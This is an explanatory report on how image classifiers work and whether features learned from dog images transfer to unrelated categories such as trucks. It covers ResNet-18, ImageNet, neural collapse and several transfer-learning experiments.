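# Pattern recognition and understanding in image classifiers: can a network trained on dogs recognise cats, houses and trucks?

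## How an image classifier works, and three ways to ask whether it generalises

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one category, or class, from a fixed list. Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which perform chains of simple arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from labelled examples. Classifiers are also a common example in a popular argument about artificial intelligence. People who make this argument say that what a network learns in order to recognise dogs doesn't help it recognise cats, houses or trucks, and that each of those needs separate training. They conclude that the network only finds patterns, which they consider neither intelligent nor alarming.

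Motherboard's *It's Way Too Early to Be Afraid of a Superintelligent AI*, now many years old, gives a fairly complete version of this view. Its author, then a graduate researcher in AI, wrote that a narrow system learns to classify images of vehicles "and that's it", and that its learning is too task-specific to serve any other purpose. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab likewise calls narrow AI incapable of transferring what it learns to tasks outside its domain. Newer versions emphasise understanding. Hackaday's *But Just What Is This ‘Artificial Intelligence’?* (2026) describes machine vision as a copy of part of the process of seeing, without the reasoning and understanding that accompany it in animals. In October 2026, spiked's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* extended this view to the most advanced models, saying that they cannot think or reason as humans do.

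The argument combines a claim about transfer (learning about dogs is useless for trucks), a claim about resources (every added category needs its own images, labels and computation) and a claim about intelligence (finding patterns is not understanding, so these systems are not the general intelligence that people fear). Any of them could be false while the others hold. Features learned on dogs might help a network identify trucks with little extra data or computation, even if the network holds no information about what a truck is for. The roboticist Brooks (2017) lists confusing performance with competence among the habits behind mistaken predictions about AI, because people judge one another's abilities by how someone does a particular task. Judging a classifier this way can lead people to underestimate it as well as overestimate it, since a network may fail at a task for a trivial reason,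 such as having no output with the right name.

### From pixels to a class name

ResNet-18 is a widely used convolutional network with 18 layers of weights. Birchfield (2026) uses it as a worked example in *Introduction to Computer Vision*. According to the preface, an AI model did most of the book's writing, but the mechanics are standard. To classify a photograph of a dog, software first resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the network's input is a block of 150,528 numbers.

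The first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across that block. At each position a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights, adds up the products and adds a constant:

$$u = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

For example, a hand-designed 3-by-3 filter can detect vertical edges if its weights are −1, 0, 1 in the top row, −2, 0, 2 in the middle and −1, 0, 1 at the bottom, with no added constant. Over a patch of even grey, the positive and negative products cancel, and the result is 0. Over a patch whose right-hand column is white (1) and the rest black (0), the result is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. ResNet-18 learns its filters during training. Its first layer has 64, each covering 7 by 7 pixels in all three colours. Each filter uses the same 147 weights at every position, so it detects the same pattern wherever it appears in the image.

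Sliding one filter over the whole picture produces a map of where its pattern occurs. The network then replaces negative values with zero (ReLU, $\max(0,u)$). Without a nonlinear step like this, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. The next layer's filters run over these maps, so they can respond to arrangements of edges, and later layers can respond to arrangements of those arrangements. The maps shrink through the network, partly because it keeps only the largest value in each small window (pooling) and partly because some filters move two steps at a time. The number of maps grows from 64 to 512. ResNet-18 also adds the input of each pair of layers to that pair's output. This shortcut helps the training signal reach the early layers.

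By the last stage, the network has turned the photograph into 512 maps of 7 by 7 values. It averages each map to get a list of 512 numbers, which is its representation of the image, written $h$ below. Each number is a feature, meaning a property of the image that the network computes on the way to its answer. The values in the earlier maps are features too. A feature might track an edge, a fur texture or a wheel, but training doesn't require it to correspond to anything with a name.

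Only the output layer deals in class names. For each class $k$ it holds 512 weights and a constant, and with them it computes a raw score, the logit:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose there were just three classes, dog, cat and horse, with logits 3, 1 and 0. Softmax gives about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

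ResNet-18 has 11,689,512 weights and constants. With 1,000 classes, the output layer accounts for 513,000 of them, about 4 per cent, or 513 per class. All the classes share the rest. A network with no output for trucks therefore certainly lacks the 513 numbers for that class, but only experiments can show whether it also lacks the features needed to recognise trucks.

Training starts from small random weights, which produce nonsense. For each labelled image the procedure computes a loss, usually the cross-entropy $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class: close to zero when the network gives the correct class a probability near one, and very large when it gives it a probability near zero. Calculus then shows how the loss would change with each logit. The answer is simply the prediction error, $p_k$ minus 1 for the correct class and $p_k$ minus 0 for every other. In the example above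 that makes −0.16 for dog, 0.11 for cat and 0.04 for horse. The chain rule carries these errors back through all the layers (backpropagation), and every weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. In practice each step averages over a small random batch of images, and the procedure repeats until the loss stops improving on images held back from training. The loss contains no mention of fur, legs or animals. Whatever lowers it gets reinforced, and if every dog in the training set happens to be standing on grass, grass will do.

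A vision transformer, the main alternative to a convolutional network, cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every list with a weighted mixture of information from all the others. The network also ends with a representation and an output layer, so the terms feature, logit and softmax have the same meanings as before.

### ImageNet and its dogs

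Most experiments in this field use ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a collection of 14,197,122 images under 21,841 headings. Researchers gathered the images from search engines and paid online workers to confirm what was in them. However, "ImageNet" usually means the subset that the organisers fixed for an annual contest. It has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes (732 to 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

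Dog breeds make up a large share of ImageNet's classes. For the 2012 contest, the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and the list has held 120 breeds since then. *Fine-grained Categorization* (2013), one team's summary of its entry in that contest, points out that breeds are hard to classify because different breeds can look nearly the same, while dogs of one breed can look very different from each other. The organisers also required that no class contain another, so a standard ImageNet network has no "dog" output. Anyone who wants a dog detector must add up the probabilities of the 120 breed outputs.

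Because the contest happened to include 120 dog classes, each with at least 732 images, a researcher can cut a dogs-only training set of at least 87,840 images out of ImageNet, train a network on that alone and compare it with one trained on other classes. But the contest's 1,000 classes also include cats and several kinds of vehicle, as Birchfield warns when comparing an ImageNet network with one trained on two classes. An off-the-shelf ImageNet network's success on trucks is therefore no evidence about what a network can learn from dogs alone.

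### What "trained on dogs" can mean

A dog/not-dog network needs only one logit, which the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts into the probability that the image shows a dog. This network can correctly classify a photograph of a truck as "not dog", but how reliably it does so may depend on which images were labelled "not dog" in its training data. If those images included trucks, the network was trained on trucks, even though they were not labelled as trucks.

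A dog/cat network has two logits, and its two probabilities sum to one whatever the picture shows. Softmax with two classes reduces to $\sigma(z_{\text{dog}} - z_{\text{cat}})$, so the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. Neither class is correct for a picture of a truck, and nor is any class in a network trained on 120 dog breeds. The 1,000-class network, however, may have the right kind of vehicle among its classes. If so, recognising a new photograph of that kind of vehicle is generalisation in the field's usual sense, to new images of old classes, which is a much weaker achievement than extending to a new class.

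### Three readings of "can it generalise to trucks?"

One way to ask whether the network generalises is to show it a truck without adding an output or changing any weights. The network cannot name the truck, so the test should not require that. A dog/not-dog network succeeds if it reliably answers "not dog". A dog/cat network can at most give a usable warning sign, such as scores on trucks that differ enough from its scores on dogs and cats for a simple threshold to separate them. Open-set recognition is the task of detecting that an image belongs to none of the trained classes.

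Another way to test whether a network generalises is to keep its features and replace its output layer. This is called transfer learning. *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (Plested and Gedeon, 2022) defines it as starting a model for the target task from weights trained on a source task, then either training those weights further or leaving them fixed. Training on the source task is called pre-training. In a linear probe, the researcher freezes the old weights and trains only a new output layer, here on labelled truck photographs. This tests whether the representation already contains the information needed to pick out trucks, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. In fine-tuning, training continues on some or all of the old weights. Birchfield fine-tunes with a step size about 30 times smaller for the old layers than for the new one, so that a handful of new images does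 not undo what the network learned in pre-training.

High accuracy on trucks doesn't by itself show that the dog training helped, because the new output layer has also been trained on trucks, as have the old layers in fine-tuning. A fair test compares the reused network with an otherwise identical one that starts from random weights and trains on the same truck photographs. A linear probe should also be compared with one on a frozen network that was never trained, since even random filters pass on some information about an image. The number of truck photographs matters too, because with a million of them fine-tuning could succeed from any starting point, even if the dog training contributed nothing. Pre-training can also leave the model worse at the new task than it would otherwise have been, which Plested and Gedeon call negative transfer.

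The third way to ask the question is about a new system trained on much broader data, either thousands of categories or images paired with text. Success would mean correctly classifying images from categories for which nobody supplied labelled examples. This includes zero-shot classification, in which the system gets only a category's name or description. Such a result would show what the same general method can do with more varied data, but the network trained on dogs would remain as narrow as before. The evidence would also be harder to assess, because the broader the training data, the harder it is to be sure that it contained no trucks.

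### A working sense of "understanding"

None of these readings settles whether a classifier understands what it classifies. Answering that with evidence first requires a definition of understanding. The working definition here is knowledge of an object that supports correct answers when surface cues change, as well as inferences about the object's parts, causes and uses. Philosophers have offered stricter definitions, some of which set conditions that no behavioural test could check.

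Reliance on surface cues is easy to test by experiment. In Scientific American's *AI's Big Challenge*, the neuroscientist Garrett Kenyon imagines a training set in which every dog wears a shiny metal tag and no cat does. A network could label all the pictures correctly by detecting tags. The tag would then be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training images but fails elsewhere. To test for this, researchers could take the tags off the dogs, or put them on the cats, and check whether the network still labels the animals correctly. Birchfield carries out a similar experiment, putting a small white square in the corner of every automobile picture but none of the cat pictures, then testing the network on images with and without the square. Changing the background, texture, pose or lighting can test for other shortcuts in the same way. Passing one of these tests shows only that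 the network does not rely on that particular cue.

Knowledge of parts, causes and uses is harder to test. Motherboard gives the example of a system that has learned to tell Jeeps from golf carts, which should also be able to infer which of them could carry more cargo. Kenyon's example is that a rock, an apple and a baseball all fall when dropped, which a child learns as a fact about objects in general. An ordinary classifier automatically fails such questions because it can only output class names. The failure could mean that its representation contains nothing about cargo space, or that it contains something the classifier has no way to express. To tell which, researchers have to train a probe for the property or put the question to a system that can answer in words.

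## What theory predicts when a dog network meets a truck

Suppose someone shows a dog/cat network a photograph of a truck and changes nothing inside the network. The output layer still computes a logit for dog and a logit for cat, say 2.0 and 0.5, and softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_{\text{dog}} = \frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0} + e^{0.5}} = \frac{7.39}{7.39 + 1.65} \approx 0.82$$

The network classifies the truck as a dog, with a probability of 82 per cent. If both logits were three times as large, 6.0 and 1.5, the probability would be about 99 per cent. With the constants in the output layer at zero, that could happen because every feature value tripled, while the proportions between the features stayed the same.

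Logits of −8.0 and −9.5 also give 82 per cent, because they too differ by 1.5. Scores that low might well mean that the picture has hardly any features of either animal, but the probabilities don't reflect this. The 82 per cent therefore makes sense only if we assume that the picture shows a dog or a cat, and it doesn't estimate how likely the truck is to be a dog.

### Certainty far from the training images

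In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, in a particular sense, most standard networks cannot be relied on to give unfamiliar pictures small differences between logits, and so probabilities near 50 per cent.

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so each unit is either on or off for any given image. For a fixed on/off pattern, the whole network computes a single formula, $f(x) = Vx + a$, where $x$ is the list of pixel values, $f(x)$ is the list of logits, $V$ is a table of weights with one row per class, and $a$ is a list of constants. Other patterns give other values of $V$ and $a$, so the space of possible inputs splits into a finite number of flat-sided regions, with one formula in each.

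Now multiply every pixel value by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves the image outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them for good. From there on, the difference between the logits is

$$f_{\text{dog}}(\alpha x) - f_{\text{cat}}(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_{\text{dog}} - v_{\text{cat}})\cdot x + (a_{\text{dog}} - a_{\text{cat}})$$

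where $v_{\text{dog}}$ and $v_{\text{cat}}$ are the two rows of $V$. The difference grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the probability of one class approaches 1. The jump from 82 to 99 per cent above is the same effect with $\alpha = 3$ and no constants.

The proof covers convolutional and residual networks with ReLU units and the usual kinds of pooling, including ResNet-18. It requires that no region give two classes identical rows in $V$, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very weak. It also excludes directions in which two classes tie exactly, which make up a vanishing share of all directions. Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax doesn't help, because a larger $\alpha$ cancels the division. The problem comes from the architecture, since Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near stored examples, give all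 classes nearly equal probabilities far from the training data.

The theorem doesn't settle what happens with an ordinary photograph of a truck, because "far away" means very large pixel values, and a truck photograph has pixel values between 0 and 1, just as a dog photograph does. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not apply directly to images. They tested the construction on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Starting from random noise, they raised $\alpha$ until the network reached 99.9 per cent confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they forced the resulting pixel values back into the valid range, the network's confidence was still above 95 per cent for 99.9 per cent of these noise images. The network was less confident on unfamiliar photographs, with an average top confidence of 0.74 to 0.80 on four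 other collections, against 0.95 on its own test images. The theorem shows that confidence can't be relied on to identify unfamiliar input in general, but how well it works on trucks has to be measured.

### Which directions the dog labels teach

The prospects are different if someone keeps the dog network's features and trains a new output layer on labelled trucks. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, proved a guarantee for this kind of reuse. They assume that a single representation $h$ underlies all the tasks, and that each task $j$ adds its own output function $f_j$. Training fits the representation and all the output functions together. The new task then reuses the fitted representation, frozen, and learns only its own output function, as in a linear probe. In simplified form, the result is

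$$\text{excess error} \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{H}) + t\,C(\mathcal{F})}{n\,t}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{F})}{m}}$$

The excess error is the expected loss on the new task beyond what the true representation and the best output function would give. There are $t$ training tasks with $n$ labelled images each, and the new task has $m$ labelled images. $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of representations the network could learn, $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of possible output functions, and $C$ measures how flexible each set is. The diversity of the training tasks is $\nu$, and $\lesssim$ means "at most, ignoring constants and logarithms".

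The number of truck photographs, $m$, appears only in $\sqrt{C(\mathcal{F})/m}$, the error term for fitting the new output layer. For a truck detector trained from nothing, the term would be roughly $\sqrt{(C(\mathcal{H}) + C(\mathcal{F}))/m}$, because the truck photographs would have to train the representation too. In ResNet-18, the output layer has 513 adjustable numbers, while the whole network has about 11.2 million. This difference shows why reusing the dog network could greatly reduce the number of truck photographs needed, but the ratio doesn't predict the size of the reduction, because networks routinely learn from far fewer images than they have weights.

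The prediction then depends on $\nu$, which measures the diversity of the training tasks. A representation's excess loss is how much worse it does than the true representation when each is paired with the best available output function. The training tasks have diversity $\nu$ if, for every candidate representation, the excess loss on the hardest new task is at most the average excess loss on the training tasks divided by $\nu$, plus a small allowance. The larger $\nu$ is, the more closely good performance in training limits how badly a representation can do on a new task.

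Suppose the true representation has two features, muzzle shape and wheels. A dog has the values (1, 0), a cat (−1, 0), a truck (0, 1) and a house (0, −1). The only training task is to tell dogs from cats, and the right output weights for it are (1, 0). A network that computes muzzle shape but always gives zero for wheels therefore has the same training loss as one that computes both features. It represents the truck and the house identically, as (0, 0), so no output layer can tell them apart, and accuracy stays at 50 per cent however many truck photographs the output layer is given.

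When the output functions are weighted sums, as here, $\nu$ equals (up to a constant factor) the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix

$$M = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} w_j w_j^{\top}$$

where $w_j$ is the list of output weights for task $j$. The eigenvalues of $M$ measure how strongly the training tasks, taken together, depend on each independent direction in the space of features. With dog/cat as the only task they are 1 and 0, so $1/\nu$ is infinite and the guarantee is empty. A second training task can repair this, by an amount that depends on how much it uses wheels:

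| Output weights of the second training task | Smallest eigenvalue of $M$ | $1/\nu$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), muzzle shape only | 0 | infinite |
| (0.96, 0.28), mostly muzzle shape | 0.02 | 50 |
| (0.6, 0.8), both features | 0.2 | 5 |
| (0, 1), wheels only | 0.5 | 2 |

The error inherited from the representation shrinks with the square root of the number of training images. Each training task therefore needs a hundred times as many images to offset an increase in $1/\nu$ from 5 to 50. Adding a hundred more tasks with weights (1, 0) would leave $\nu$ at zero. By this reasoning, 120 dog breeds give a better basis for transfer than one dog/cat distinction to the extent that telling breeds apart uses more features, and the number of classes only sets an upper limit on how many it can use.

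The theorem gives conditions under which transfer must work. When $\nu$ is zero, it does not determine whether transfer works, so the example does not prove that dog features fail on trucks. Dog/cat training allows the network to drop the wheel feature, but nothing in the loss rewards dropping it. A filter that responds to the curve of an ear may also respond to the curve of a tyre.

A more awkward problem is that Tripuraneni and colleagues assume all tasks draw on the same pool of images, with only the labels changing. Training a network only on photographs of dogs and then applying it to trucks violates this assumption. Recent theory has begun to deal with such mismatches. *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026), which is about dynamical systems rather than photographs, adds a factor to its guarantee for the largest ratio between how often an input occurs in the new task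 and how often it occurs in training. If half the images in the new task were trucks of a kind that made up one in a thousand training images, the ratio would be 500. If training included no trucks, the ratio would have no limit and there would be no guarantee of this type.

*Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data* (2026) restates the diversity condition without matrices, requiring that any representation that nearly fits the training tasks also nearly fits the new one. The network that puts a zero in place of wheels is a counterexample, since it fits the dog/cat task perfectly and the truck/house task not at all. Both works refine the condition, but neither shows that real dog networks meet it.

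### Neural collapse: one point per class

Long training may also remove information that the training labels don't require. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three families of network on seven image collections, including ImageNet. They kept training long after the networks classified practically every training image correctly, which is common practice because the loss can still fall as the probabilities given to the correct labels approach 1.

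In this late phase, the representations of all training images in a class converge on one point, the class mean. The class means also spread out symmetrically around their common centre. Measured from that centre, they approach equal lengths, and the cosine of the angle between any two approaches $-1/(C-1)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. With two classes the means point in opposite directions, with three they are 120 degrees apart, and with 120 they are almost at right angles. The output weights for each class line up with its mean, and the network comes to assign each image to the class with the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues named this pattern neural collapse and considered it beneficial because accuracy on test images and resistance to small disturbances improved at the same time.

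If a dog/cat network collapsed completely, its representations would reduce to two points, one for dogs and one for cats. A pug and a greyhound would have identical representations, and the 512 features together would encode only whether the image shows a dog or a cat.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, use this to argue that collapse is bad for transfer. Suppose a network learns to sort CIFAR-10 into two groups, animals and objects, of five classes each. If every new image also landed on one of two points, no output layer could score above 20 per cent on the original ten classes, because it could name only one class correctly in each group. The argument is sound, but real networks don't reach this limit. Hui and colleagues found that only training images collapse. A ResNet-18's representations of CIFAR-10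 test images stayed substantially spread out, so some of the differences between pugs and greyhounds should survive too.

They then ran a milder version of the thought experiment. They trained a ResNet-18 to separate four kinds of vehicle from four kinds of animal, saved copies during training, and fine-tuned each copy to name all eight kinds using 10,000 fresh images. The more collapsed a copy was, the lower its final accuracy. But the more collapsed copies had presumably also trained for longer, so this experiment can't separate the effect of collapse from other effects of long training.

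### The case that collapse extends to new classes

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They measure collapse for a pair of classes by comparing the spread within each class with the distance between them:

$$V = \frac{\text{Var}_1 + \text{Var}_2}{2\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the class means, and each variance is the average squared distance of a class's images from its mean. If both variances are 1 and the means are 10 apart, $V$ is 0.01. A small $V$ on new classes makes them easy to learn. For $k$ classes with $n$ labelled images each, a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average has an expected error of at most $16(k-1)V(1 + 1/n)$. With two classes, five images of each and $V = 0.01$, the bound is about 19 per cent. At $V = 0.1$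 it is 192 per cent, which is above the maximum possible error, so the bound is useful only when collapse on the new classes is strong.

Their main theorem describes when a small $V$ carries over to classes the network was not trained on. The expected $V$ for two new classes is at most the average over the training classes, plus terms that shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{l}$, where $l$ is the number of training classes. In the experiments, they varied $l$ from 5 to 60 and tested on groups of five unseen classes. As $l$ rose, $V$ on the unseen classes fell and accuracy from five labelled images per class improved. On most of the image collections, though, $V$ remained much higher on the unseen classes than on the training classes.

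The theorem assumes that the training classes and the new classes are drawn at random from the same pool. Dogs and trucks could both come from a pool of everyday objects, but 120 dog breeds are far from a random sample of that pool. The result does support learning a 121st breed from a few photographs. A dog/cat network has the further problem of having only two training classes ($l = 2$).

The theorem also assumes that the network keeps the means of different classes at least some minimum distance apart, and this explains much of the disagreement with Hui and colleagues. Collapse can shrink the spread within a new class, which lowers $V$, or it can pull two new classes together, which raises $V$. In the animals-and-objects example, trucks and ships carry the same training label, so full collapse brings the distance between them to zero. The new classes in the experiments of Galanti and colleagues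 had never shared a label, but even then, according to the review *Neural Collapse* (2022), one anomalous pair of new classes can make the bound useless. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) finds the same division in the literature, where reports of harm come from moving from coarse classes to finer ones, while a collapsed final layer is compatible with good transfer from a large dataset to a small one.

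### Newer results on direction and depth

Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, refine the measure by counting only the spread along the line joining two class means, since only that spread can put an image closer to the wrong mean. Suppose the truck and house means are 10 apart, and each class has a variance of 1 along that line and 99 in total across all other directions. $V$ is then 1, and the older bound is useless. The directional version is $1/10^2 = 0.01$, and if the class means are known exactly, at most 4 per cent of trucks end up closer to the house mean. With only a few photographs, the means are uncertain, which adds an error that depends on the total spread and shrinks as more photographs are added.

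Luthra and colleagues studied self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, and found that the spread along the lines separating classes fell sharply during training, even where the total spread remained large. They also proved that if a representation has little spread along the separating lines for two independent, evenly balanced ways of sorting the same images, those lines must be nearly at right angles. A network can therefore keep several distinctions at once with little interference. This does not imply that training on dog labels produces a line separating trucks from houses, since those labels don't train the network to make that distinction.

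Collapse seems to help the unchanged network reject a truck. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, trained a VGG17 network on 100 ImageNet classes and compared its layers using four collections of unfamiliar images. More collapsed layers were better at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones (a correlation of 0.77) but worse as a basis for learning the unfamiliar categories (−0.60). Tight clusters leave more empty space in which an unfamiliar image can stand out. However, the layers were at different depths, so they differed in more than their degree of collapse. For rejection, the researchers score an image by the logarithm of $\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which preserves the overall level of the logits that softmax cancels. The score is 2.2 for logits of 2.0 and 0.5, and −7.8 for logits of −8.0 and −9.5.

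Harun and colleagues therefore split the two jobs. They add a term to the training loss that rewards a spread-out representation, using its entropy, $H$:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L - \lambda H$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward. As every class shrinks to a point, $H$ falls towards minus infinity, so complete collapse becomes infinitely costly. This keeps the images of a class apart, though it doesn't guarantee that the differences it keeps are ones a truck detector needs. A separate block of layers after this representation is then free to collapse, and does the rejecting.

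An ordinary dog network has no such division, but its layers collapse to different degrees. In a preliminary test on handwritten digits, Hui and colleagues found that the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the first layer collapsed least. If image networks behave the same way, a truck detector built from a dog network should work better with features from a layer before the last hidden one, particularly if the network was trained on dogs for a long time.

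## Experiments that reuse a network for unrelated categories

Mohamud and Brink (2025), in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, came close to testing this report's question. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats, using 20,000 photographs from a contest on the website Kaggle, and then used it to sort pictures of other things. After 200 passes through the training set, the network classified about 94 per cent of 5,000 test photographs correctly. The new tasks used photographs from Open Images, a large public collection, with equal numbers in each class.

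| New task | Training images | Test images | Network unchanged | New output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel or bed | 1,348 | 338 | High accuracy | Higher still |
| Cattle or bed | 3,680 | 920 | High accuracy | Higher still |
| Coffee or coin | 2,296 | 574 | Slightly worse than chance | Improved |
| Coffee or bread | 3,680 | 920 | Slightly worse than chance | Improved |

The unchanged network could still answer only "dog" or "cat", so to score it, someone has to decide which new category each answer stands for. Here, "dog" stood for camel or cattle and "cat" for bed. Scored this way, the network could tell camels from beds quite well despite having had no training labels for either, but it could not do the same for coffee and coins.

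Mohamud and Brink suggest that the backgrounds explain the difference. Dogs, camels and cattle mostly appear outdoors, while cats and beds mostly appear indoors. A network that had partly learned to tell outdoor scenes from indoor ones would therefore sort camels from beds without knowing anything about either. Coffee, coins and bread have no such connection to dogs and cats.

Mohamud and Brink present this as speculation, and their experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. A camel has a long muzzle and long legs, which may make it look more like a dog than a cat. Cats also like to lie on beds, so some of the cat photographs may have contained bedding. Photographs of camels in barns and beds on lawns would help separate these possibilities, but the experiment didn't include any.

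The gains from a new output layer may not all come from the network's training on dogs and cats. The new layer was itself trained on between 1,348 and 3,680 labelled photographs, and there was no comparison with an untrained network.

### Why success may be luck

Mohamud and Brink also built a small mathematical model in which they could control the relationship between the two tasks. In its simplest form, each image has just two features. The first, $x_1$, determines the original label (dog or cat, say), and the second, $x_2$, determines the new label (indoors or outdoors). Each label is positive with probability $\sigma(x_1)$ or $\sigma(x_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The correlation between the features is $\alpha$. The network computes a single score,

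$$s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

and learns its weights from the original labels alone, with a small penalty on the sum of the squared weights.

When $\alpha$ is 0, the network learns to ignore $x_2$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, it gives the two features equal weight, even though only $x_1$ determines the label. At $\alpha = 1$ the features are identical, so weights of (1, 0) and (½, ½) produce the same score. The squared weights sum to 1 in the first case and ½ in the second, so the penalty is lower when the network uses both features.

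The score can then predict the new label too. It could do so even if $w_2$ were zero, because $x_1$ helps predict $x_2$ whenever the two are correlated. If the features are normally distributed and $\alpha$ is 0.5, they have the same sign two-thirds of the time. With a negative correlation, the unchanged network does worse than chance, but retraining the output weight fixes this by reversing its sign. With no correlation, no output weight can make the score useful for the new task.

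Many weak correlations between features can produce a strong correlation between two tasks. Suppose each task depends on the sum of 100 features, and every pair of features, within and across the tasks, has a correlation of 0.05. The two sums then have a correlation of 0.84. A photograph contains many weak clues of this kind, such as the colour of the light, a patch of grass or the edge of a carpet.

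This is why Mohamud and Brink say that whoever reuses the network may "just be lucky". The dog/cat network sorts camels from beds if the new photographs happen to repeat a pattern in the old ones, which the person reusing it usually can't measure beforehand. If the next photographs showed the same camels in indoor stables, accuracy could fall to chance or below.

### Transfer without any correlation

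Luck of this kind isn't the whole explanation. In another experiment, Mohamud and Brink placed two digits side by side in one image. They trained a network to name the left digit, then froze it and trained a new output layer to name the right one. With probability $\beta$ the right digit matched the left, and otherwise it was random. The probability that both digits are, say, 7 is then

$$\frac{\beta}{10} + \frac{1-\beta}{100} = \frac{1 + 9\beta}{100}$$

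Subtracting the 1/100 expected from independent digits leaves a covariance of $9\beta/100$. The variance of "this digit is a 7" is 9/100 on each side, so the correlation between the two labels is exactly $\beta$.

Accuracy on the right digit rose with $\beta$, as in the two-feature model. Even at $\beta = 0$, the new layer scored above the 10 per cent expected from guessing, so the network had kept some information about the right half of the image. In a network without convolutions, the new layer scored about 49 per cent when both digits were handwritten, and 69 per cent when the left digit came from a photographed house number and the right one was handwritten. It scored only 19 or 20 per cent when the right digit was a house number.

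For these figures, the researchers set the starting weights for the right half to zero. Training still changed those weights slightly, and the new output layer could use these changes. Random starting weights gave similar results.

Convolutional networks did better still when $\beta$ was low. They apply the same filters at every position, so a filter that has learned to detect a curved stroke on the left also works on the right. This is a more dependable basis for transfer than a shared background. However, both tasks in this experiment use the same ten digits, so they share far more visual patterns than dogs and trucks do.

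Retraining more of the later layers also raised accuracy, but it mattered less when $\beta$ was high. Mohamud and Brink conjecture that this could help diagnose how closely two tasks are correlated. The correlation is probably close if a new output layer alone gives good results, and probably not if most of the network must be retrained.

### Which layers carry over

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured how useful each layer's features are for new categories in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two groups of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 images in each group. They trained an eight-layer convolutional network on A and copied its first few layers into a new network. They then froze the copied layers and trained the remaining layers on B from random weights. If the new network was as accurate as one trained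 entirely on B, the copied layers were as useful for B as layers trained on B.

They repeated this with one to seven copied layers. With seven, only the output layer is new, so the test is a linear probe.

The experiment also had a control, in which the copied layers came from a network trained on B. The categories were unchanged, so any loss of accuracy must come from cutting the network in two and retraining the upper part. Accuracy did fall, mainly when the cut came after the fourth or fifth layer. Neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during the original training, and retraining the upper layers couldn't restore that arrangement while the lower ones stayed frozen. Yosinski and colleagues call this fragile co-adaptation. Without the control, this loss would have looked like a failure to transfer to new categories.

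The first two layers of the A network worked almost perfectly for B. Their filters mostly detect edges and patches of colour, as nearly every network trained on photographs learns to do. Freezing the third layer as well reduced accuracy slightly, and freezing more layers reduced it further. Up to the fifth layer, most of the loss came from broken co-adaptation. In layers six and seven, it came mainly from features that were too specific to A's categories. With all seven layers frozen, accuracy was about 8 percentage points below the 62.5 per cent that a network trained on B achieved.

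More surprisingly, networks with fine-tuned layers copied from A did better than networks trained only on B, by 1.6 points on average and by 2.1 points when the researchers kept at least five layers. Networks with fine-tuned layers copied from B itself trained for just as long without a similar gain, so the benefit seems to have come from the A images. The gain appeared even though B already had 645,000 labelled images.

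A random split leaves related categories in both halves. ImageNet has 13 classes of cats and their wild relatives, so each half gets six or seven of them, along with about 60 dog breeds. Yosinski and colleagues therefore made a second split, into 551 classes of man-made things and 449 of natural things. They used ImageNet's hierarchy to sort most classes and placed the last 68 by hand, counting pizza as man-made and a volcano as natural.

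This division puts dogs on one side and trucks on the other. With all seven layers frozen, the loss averaged about 25 points, three times as much as with the random split. The loss also grew faster with each additional frozen layer. But the earliest features carried over. Freezing the first layer did no harm even between natural and man-made things, as Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) summarise the result in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*

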